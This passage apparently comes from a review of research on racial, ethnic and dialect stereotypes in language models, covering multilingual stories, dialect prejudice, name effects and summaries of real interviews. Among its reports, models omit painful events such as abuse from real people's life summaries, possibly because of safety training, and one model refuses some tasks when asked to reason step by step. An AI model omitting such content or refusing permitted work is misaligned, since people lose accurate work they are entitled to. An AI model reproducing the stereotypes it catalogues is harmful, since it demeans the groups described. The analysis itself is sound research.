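The language of the prompt strongly affects where the characters come from. Among characters whose origin was clear, 84% were South Asian in Hindi stories and 78% were European in Ukrainian ones. In Spanish stories, 67% were Latin American and only 9% were European. In French stories, 31% were European, 24% North African and 10% sub-Saharan African.

In English, 37% of these characters were Latin American and 33% North American. The percentages leave out stories that never mention an origin, which may explain some of the difference from the nearly all-White casts in the last section. An English story is more likely to mention that someone was born in Mexico than in Ohio, so North American characters are probably undercounted.

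Le Jeune and colleagues report that English stories often portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Each of their tests covers only two attributes, so none directly measures the combination of being Latin American, an immigrant and poorly educated. The link between Latin America and basic education also appears in all ten languages, not just English. English stands out more for the number of harmful associations about Latin Americans. The median model had 2.56 more of them in English than its average in the other nine languages, and only one of the 23 models had fewer. A rough calculation from the published totals gives nearly four per model in English and fewer than two in the other languages.

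To test this kind of shift more generally, the researchers chose minority groups for each language in advance. They predicted that each group would attract more harmful associations in that language than in others. The table shows every significant increase.

| Language | Group | Median increase in harmful associations per model |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin Americans | 2.56 |
| English | South Asians | 0.79 |
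| French | Sub-Saharan Africans | 1.67 |
| French | Jewish people | 0.57 |
| Italian | Sub-Saharan Africans | 1.67 |
| Dutch | Middle Easterners | 0.75 |
| Chinese | South-East Asians | 0.88 |

Of the 26 tests of minority groups with enough data, seven went in the predicted direction, four went in the opposite direction and 15 showed no significant difference. Le Jeune and colleagues say that the results confirmed the prediction apart from two exceptions, but that summary leaves out the 15 tests with no significant difference. Muslims were one of the chosen minorities in eight languages, and harmful associations about them did not increase significantly in any of the eight.

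The number of characters from a group may also affect these counts. If a language produces hardly any Latin American characters, an association with them is unlikely to reach statistical significance. If nearly all characters are Latin American, as in Portuguese, there is little room for Latin Americans to be overrepresented among the poor. English falls between the two, so some of its excess may come from how many of its characters are Latin American. Counting only associations from stories whose prompts state the character's origin could avoid this problem, because each model wrote 36 such stories per region in every language.

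Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages. This probably exaggerates how much the languages differ, because with only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, a test can easily miss a moderate association. If an association were equally strong in all ten languages but had only a 20% chance of passing the test in each, it would appear in two of them on average.

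*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compared about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages and found that patterns in English did not always appear in the others, particularly in languages with fewer resources for training models. Testing only in English would miss these differences.

### Origin, class and migration

One exception to the researchers' prediction shows how hard it is to say which attribute an association is about. They expected fewer harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages whose speakers they treated as mainly Christian, but found more. Most of these associations concerned poor education and illiteracy, which have little to do with religion.

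The researchers looked at 26,712 English stories with a Christian main character. The character was poor in 78% of the stories, an immigrant in 48% and Latin American in 46%, and worked in a manual trade in 42%. They concluded that "Christian" leads models to write about a working-class immigrant from Latin America, whose other traits then look like associations with Christianity.

The associations for origin have the same problem. Suppose that half of all poor characters have only a basic education, wherever they come from, and that no other characters do. If a model makes 80% of its Latin American characters poor but only 40% of its European ones, then 40% of the Latin Americans and 20% of the Europeans will have only a basic education. Education would appear to depend on origin, although in these stories it depends only on income.

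Comparing Latin American and European characters with the same income would help separate the effect of origin from that of income, and the published data should allow this. Le Jeune and colleagues did not make the comparison, partly because it requires assumptions about which attribute causes which. Even if income explained the difference, that would not rule out stereotyping, because the prompt stated only the origin and the model made more of the Latin Americans poor.

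### Who judged the harm

The panel had 247 members, all living in the United Kingdom. Of these, 89.9% were White, 4.0% Black, 3.2% Asian and 2.8% of mixed ethnicity. Each member rated 50 associations, and each association received about eight ratings. The panel's ten or so Black members gave roughly 500 ratings in total, so at least two-thirds of the 1,580 associations had no Black rater.

Le Jeune and colleagues chose a panel from a single country because people from different cultures might disagree so much that the average would mean little. They accept that such a panel can miss stereotypes familiar only elsewhere, and they treat their counts as lower bounds. But people can also wrongly see harm in an association they know little about, so a different panel might remove some associations from the list as well as add others.

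With eight raters, an association's label can depend on one or two people. In the table above, basic education has the same lift for Latin America and Oceania, but the average harm ratings were 3.3 and 4.6 respectively. An average of 3.3 with a median of at least 4 means a bare majority saw harm and others clearly disagreed. The raters also saw only the association, not the stories, so they could not judge whether a poorly educated Mexican character was a cliché or a well-drawn person.

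The panel also judged whether each pattern is common in real life. Most raters thought the link between low income and being an immigrant is common, but not the link between finance and being Jewish. The study can't show whether the models exaggerate real differences, because these judgments are beliefs rather than statistics.

The 23 models rated the same associations, and their average ratings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.62 with the panel's. The agreement is better than it looks, because the panel's averages are noisy. Ratings of the same association typically varied by about one point, so an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.36, while the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.59. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.8 with this panel.

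The models gave lower harm ratings than the panel to stereotypes about immigration status, religion, education, income, employment, age, marital status, politics and living in a city or the countryside. They gave higher ratings to stereotypes about gender. Their ratings for geographic origin were also slightly higher, but not significantly. The significant gaps were all small, at no more than about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

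These gaps still matter to a developer who wants a model to check its own stories. Many of the associations in the table connect an origin with schooling or income, and models are more lenient than the panel about stereotypes involving either. A model might flag an openly ethnic stereotype but not a character who is a poor immigrant with little education.

### Telling models to be fair

The researchers also tested whether an extra instruction would reduce stereotyping. All 23 models wrote stories from 3,555 prompts in three versions. The "neutral" version had no such instruction, the "positive" one included a request for "fairness and objectivity", and the "negative" one included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. These labels refer to the wording of the instruction. Unlike Pan and colleagues' prompts, none of the versions specified happy or unhappy events.

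| Version | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 393 | 94 |
| Positive (be fair and objective) | 379 | 94 |
| Negative (no stereotypes) | 327 | 81 |

The paper's main text says the positive version encourages diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording in the appendix doesn't mention diversity or inclusion. The positive version therefore tested a general request for fairness, which made no measurable difference, rather than a request for diverse characters.

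Forbidding stereotypes reduced total associations by 17%, a statistically significant drop. Harmful associations fell by 14%, from 94 to 81, which is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Cao and colleagues, who tested only six models, had found no significant improvement from a similar instruction.

Harmful associations made up 24% of the total in the neutral version and 25% in the version that forbade stereotypes, so the instruction doesn't seem to have affected them in particular. The total count may have fallen because models included fewer details about their characters. Comparing how often each attribute was unknown in the three versions would help check this. If unknown origins and education levels became more common, the lower count would partly reflect vaguer stories.

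## Racial cues from names, dialect and real people's words

Names and dialect can lead a model to very different associations than an explicit statement of race does, and the difference is largest for dialect. Models that praised Black people when asked about them directly gave much harsher descriptions of people who wrote in a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

### The same message in two dialects

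African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" means that this happens regularly. Since about 1960, linguists have measured attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this technique to language models. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a translation of each into standard American English, into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be". They recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set, in which the tweets in the two dialects did not match in meaning, gave similar results.

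An adjective's score is the average, over all the pairs, of the logarithm of a ratio:

score = average of ln(probability after the dialect tweet / probability after the standard tweet)

The top adjectives are the ones that the dialect makes more likely, which aren't necessarily the ones the model would choose. In an invented example, "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after a dialect tweet and 0.2% after the standard version, so the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.41. "Musical" has a probability of 1.1% after the dialect tweet and 1.0% after the standard version, which gives a logarithm of only 0.10. "Lazy" therefore ranks higher, although the model is still more than three times as likely to write "musical" after the dialect tweet.

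The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933. Participants picked from a list the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. In 1933, the top five for Black Americans were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid".

### Praise for the group, contempt for the dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, all of which developers have long since replaced. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), lists the top five adjectives for each model. The table shows three of them.

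| Model | Asked about Black people | Given the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

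GPT-2 produced unfavourable adjectives for both Black people and the dialect. The two models that OpenAI had trained on human ratings produced favourable adjectives for Black people but unfavourable ones for the dialect. A comparison of GPT-3.5 with its predecessor suggests that this training helped to produce the contrast. On a scale from -2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for Black people rose from 0.22 in the predecessor to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while for the dialect it did not change significantly (-1.15 to -1.03). Larger models also showed less prejudice against Black people when asked directly, but more against the dialect.

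These results fit the earlier finding that chat models mostly responded to explicit racial cues with flattering clichés. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers' filters and human raters removed the racism people easily recognise, but that nobody had trained the models to treat the two dialects alike.

Hofmann and colleagues also say that the models associated dialect speakers with more negative stereotypes than any about African Americans recorded in experiments with people. This claim is less secure than the contrast itself, because the Princeton participants picked the words that best described a group, whereas the score is highest for words that best distinguish two ways of writing. A word like "religious" could be a strong stereotype of Black Americans and still score low, because a tweet about a bad dream gives no hint of religion in either dialect.

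### Which jobs go with the dialect

The same method produced scores for 84 occupations. Cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian were among those the models associated most strongly with the dialect. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest association. Jobs with a stronger association tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

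The average score was -0.046, so a typical job was about 5% less likely to follow a dialect tweet than a standard one. Hofmann and colleagues also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others.

None of this evidence comes from fiction, and a slightly higher probability for "cook" is very different from a plot. When models write in the dialect, their text may be closer to the flattering personas discussed earlier. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such text tended to contain stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in an extremely positive tone. It tested GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models from Google and Meta.

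### Repeating the test on newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the same pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When given one tweet at a time, all three models favoured the standard version, but many of the gaps were small or moderate. The gap was below 0.2 standard deviations for "determination" and between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation".

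The largest gaps were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are partly judgments of the wording itself. A low articulation score may reflect the standard of correct English taught in schools, and it is weaker evidence of how the model imagines the writer than "lazy" is.

Showing the models both versions side by side widened most of the gaps, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. A story with two characters who speak differently sets up a similar comparison, so a model might also exaggerate the difference between them, though the study did not test stories.

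Kondapally and colleagues then labelled each tweet with the name of its dialect. When the tweets were shown side by side, the labels widened the gaps further for two of the three models. The researchers describe this as contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which explicit questions drew favourable answers. But those questions asked about Black people without showing a tweet, whereas these models were given the dialect and its label together. A model can produce favourable answers about Black people in general and still rate a text lower when a label confirms that it isn't in standard English.

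The broadest replication, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), compares dialect with names across 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographical texts in which only the name varied. In the other, they judged 35 pairs of short texts in the two dialects.

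Dialect had by far the larger effect. When a text was in African American English, the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the models, fell by 77 percentage points for whether the tone was professional, 69 for whether the writer was educated, 31 for hireability and 18 for intelligence. The share for hireability fell in every model.

Black names, by contrast, raised hireability by 3 points, and Arab names raised it by 8. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for name discrimination in hiring because this bias is well known and easy to test for. The names still lowered some other ratings. Models rated people with Black names 6 points lower on self-discipline. They rated people with Asian names 3 points lower on leadership, though 4 points higher on intelligence. Hispanic names made models 2 points more likely to describe someone as poor.

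Most of the name effects were too small to establish in any one model. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, group and question (4%) were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' frequent agreement on the direction of the effects is better evidence. For example, 18 of 19 rated people with Asian names as less confident. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models saw the same texts and names and probably learned from similar data.

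### Fifteen sentence pairs and an added critic

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller replication, with 15 sentence pairs and three models. Its eight tasks included choosing adjectives, jobs and names for the writer. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 gave some of its answers, out of 15 sentences per dialect.

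| Answer | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 14 | 7 |
| Lazy | 3 | 10 |
| Dirty | 1 | 8 |
| Janitor (the alternative was software engineer) | 8 | 14 |

A gap as large as the one for janitors would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the model treated the dialects alike. The other two models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, showed little or no gap on that question. When they could name any job, the models more often suggested musician or construction worker for speakers of the dialect and teacher, counsellor or journalist for speakers of standard English. Claude Haiku also gave the dialect speakers names such as Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone, so it apparently associated the dialect with Black men.

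The pairs do not match perfectly. One of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't", and one of the dialect sentences adds "as hell" to a remark about being tired. Some of the difference may therefore be due to informality or swearing.

Ullasci and colleagues then tried three changes to the set-up. In the first, they told the model to act as an unbiased linguist. In the second, they told it to reason step by step about whether a judgment depended on dialect. In the last, one copy of the model wrote an answer, another criticised it for unsupported assumptions, and a third revised it. A separate language model rated the bias in every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the dialect than for standard English.

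| Set-up | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Unbiased role | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Writer, critic and reviser | 0.38 | 0.51 | -0.04 |

The version with a critic had the smallest gap for all three models. With 15 sentences and eight tasks, each average presumably covers 120 answers. If so, the improvement is roughly 3.3 standard errors for Claude Haiku and 1.8 for Llama, and the Llama result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Phi-4 Mini had little bias to remove. The critic also checked for much the same faults as the model that rated the answers, which would favour this version even if human readers noticed no difference.

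Step-by-step reasoning narrowed Claude Haiku's gap, partly because the model began to refuse some of the tasks, but it widened Llama's. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models built to reason through a problem before answering. In its test, a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. A model that gave 80% of the unpleasant words to Black people and 70% of the pleasant ones to White people would score 0.8 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no bias. As the title indicates, reasoning reduced bias only selectively, so a developer can't assume that a reasoning model is free of such associations.

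### What a dialect conveys besides race

People often take African American English as a sign of class and education as well as race, and in a tweet it also looks informal. A model that associates the dialect with cooks may be responding to any of these. Hofmann and colleagues tested two other explanations: a general bias against dialects, using Appalachian English, a regional dialect whose speakers are mostly White, and a bias against nonstandard text, using text with random errors. They concluded that neither was enough to explain the results.

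In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate race from prestige using two Nigerian varieties of English. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety that educated people use, while many Nigerians dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. A language model translated 260 standard American sentences into both, and two native speakers checked the results. Ten open-weight models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates. The table shows the average scores as changes in probability relative to standard American English.

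| Variety | Negative adjectives | Positive adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 17% more likely | 11% less likely |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13% more likely | 7% to 10% more likely, depending on the setting |
| Nigerian Standard English | 15% less likely | 5% more likely |

These figures don't support the abstract's claim that Nigerian Pidgin received the harshest treatment overall. Only African American English had a consistently bad effect. Pidgin made both kinds of adjective more likely, including "loud" and "quiet" for roommates, and the adjective that rose most was "foreign", in judgments of neighbours. The effects were modest. Changing "likes red" to "likes blue" moved the scores by nearly as much on average, so the pattern of adjectives is more informative than the size of the changes.

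The two Nigerian varieties had opposite effects on negative adjectives, which prejudice against Nigerians can't by itself explain. Abdullah and Orji conclude that models respond to prestige as well as identity. But the models may not have recognised the formal variety as Nigerian. They predicted it more easily than the standard American sentences, which were translations of tweets, so they may have treated it simply as more polished writing.

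The models gave the most negative adjectives to the varieties they predicted least well, with a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to the negative adjectives, but the correlation has only four data points, one for each variety, and isn't statistically significant.

A model may portray speakers of the dialect less favorably because of race or because of class. The difference may matter little to the speakers, but a study of racial stereotypes should try to separate the two by comparing the dialect with other informal, low-prestige ways of writing, not only with standard English.

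### Names in South African stories

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two unfinished stories about South Africans. In one, a named character gets out of bed. In the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and looks forward to telling the family. They used 12 names in each story, which made 96 story prompts across the four chatbots. Another 16 prompts about economic development brought the total to 112.

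McKenna and Tshuma found that characters with Black African names usually lived in townships or on the edge of a city. They were poor, their families had made sacrifices for them, and they hoped for something better. McKenna and Tshuma describe Black characters as "defined by what they must overcome" and White ones as "defined by where they are going". In one of ChatGPT's stories, Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him and carries a notebook of goals that sometimes seem impossibly big. Schalk, whose name is Afrikaans, has a month-by-month plan that ends with joining the engineering society at university.

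In this contrast, the chatbots treated hardship as a natural part of a Black character's life, even though neither opening asked for any. Several of the Black male characters had also lost their fathers before the story began. The hardship need not be racism, and the tone is kind throughout.

The examples are not fully comparable because the stories evidently continue different openings. Mthokozisi's continues the one about getting out of bed, while Schalk's continues the one about the certificate, which naturally leads to plans for university. Grok's stories about Nompilo Tshuma and Schalk seem to have the same problem, and one is about a woman and the other about a man. McKenna and Tshuma report that female characters in general had feelings and relationships where male characters had plans, so gender could explain part of that contrast.

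McKenna and Tshuma call the study small and exploratory. They report no counts, and they read the stories knowing the characters' names, two of which were their own. A stronger study would generate many stories for each name, compare only stories with the same opening and character gender, and have readers judge them with the names hidden. The readers could, for example, count the characters who already have a university place.

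A name can also suggest several things at once. "Schalk" suggests an Afrikaans speaker as well as a White man, and so perhaps a particular university. The opening about getting out of bed did not mention South Africa, so the name was also the only clue to the country. ChatGPT gave a character named Sioux McKenna an apartment overlooking Central Park in New York, but when McKenna was logged in to her own account, the character became a South African researcher who drinks rooibos tea. Names can suggest age and religion as well, which is a reason to use many names per group and to state the character's home town and schooling.

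### When the name belongs to the user

ChatGPT can also have access to the name of the person asking for the story. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether users' names change the answers they get. The researchers work for OpenAI, so they could use real conversations. They had the model answer the first message of a chat twice, giving the user a different name each time, such as Mary and then John.

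A second language model compared the two answers and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. For example, a pair would count if the chatbot suggested nursing when Mary asked for career advice and medicine when John did. Such a difference could also happen by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of pairs that fit it. If 3% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%.

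For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% over random English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender, except in conversations about travel, such as recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the answers.

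The ratings for race are less reliable because the model that assigned them agreed less with human raters about race than about gender. Further training, including training on human feedback, made the measured biases 3 to 12 times smaller in the cases the researchers checked. Hofmann and colleagues had found no such improvement for dialect.

These rates are far below the gaps in most audits, partly because most requests leave little room for a stereotype. A calculation or code comes out the same for everyone. If 2% of requests were for stories and 2% of those produced a harmful stereotype, the overall rate would be 0.04%, assuming no other requests produced one. Auditors also choose tasks and names that bring out differences. Ullasci and colleagues made their models choose between a janitor and a software engineer, and Törnberg used the most distinctive names available for each group.

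The cue is also weaker in real use because the name belongs to the user, not to a character in the story. If a user called Lakisha asks for a story about a dragon, the model may ignore the name. The judging model is also given only two answers at a time, so it can miss patterns that audits find by counting across thousands of stories.

The low rates come from tests that changed the name but kept the message the same, a method that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge misses biases linked to writing style and topic. In Törnberg's study, dialect changed hireability about ten times as much as a Black name did, so a user who writes in African American English might get noticeably different answers even if the name alone has almost no effect. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 cases over 100 million conversations.

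### Summaries of real lives

A summary of someone's life, unlike an invented story, can be checked for accuracy. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open-weight models summarise interviews in which 154 Americans described the chapters of their lives. The participants were 57% White and 43% Black. Each model wrote five summaries per interview and listed the person's core values, then repeated the task with an added sentence giving the person's race and gender.

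Without that sentence, summaries of White men's stories shifted towards positive language more than summaries of other groups' stories did, and had the largest increases in words linked to competence. Summaries of Black men's stories shifted towards warmth. The models were responding to what people said and how they said it, so differences in the interviews may partly explain these shifts.

The added sentence gives a cleaner test because the interview stays the same. When the sentence identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness among his values. One Llama model listed hard work more often for White men and less often for White women. Another listed perseverance less often for Black women, the opposite of what the "strong Black woman" stereotype would predict.

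Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in about 21% of their ratings of summaries of Black interviewees for two of the models and 8% for the third. They found none in the summaries of White interviewees. Only four of the eight interviewees were Black, so these percentages are rough. The researchers partly disagreed with the automated measures, rating the two Llama models' summaries of Black people as less warm than those of White people.

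In one of their examples, a Black participant described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with White people, and a model's summary turned this into a "hatred for white people". In another, a man talked about early success at school and then addiction connected with his family, but the summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction.

The most consistent complaint was that the models left out or played down painful events that real people had chosen to describe. They repeatedly omitted a brother's death from one story, and in another they ignored a woman's long account of childhood sexual abuse. The chatbots in the South African study did the opposite, giving invented Black characters hardships that nobody had requested. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training may be one cause of the omissions. Most of the measured differences between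 groups were small, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from testing the leading commercial models.
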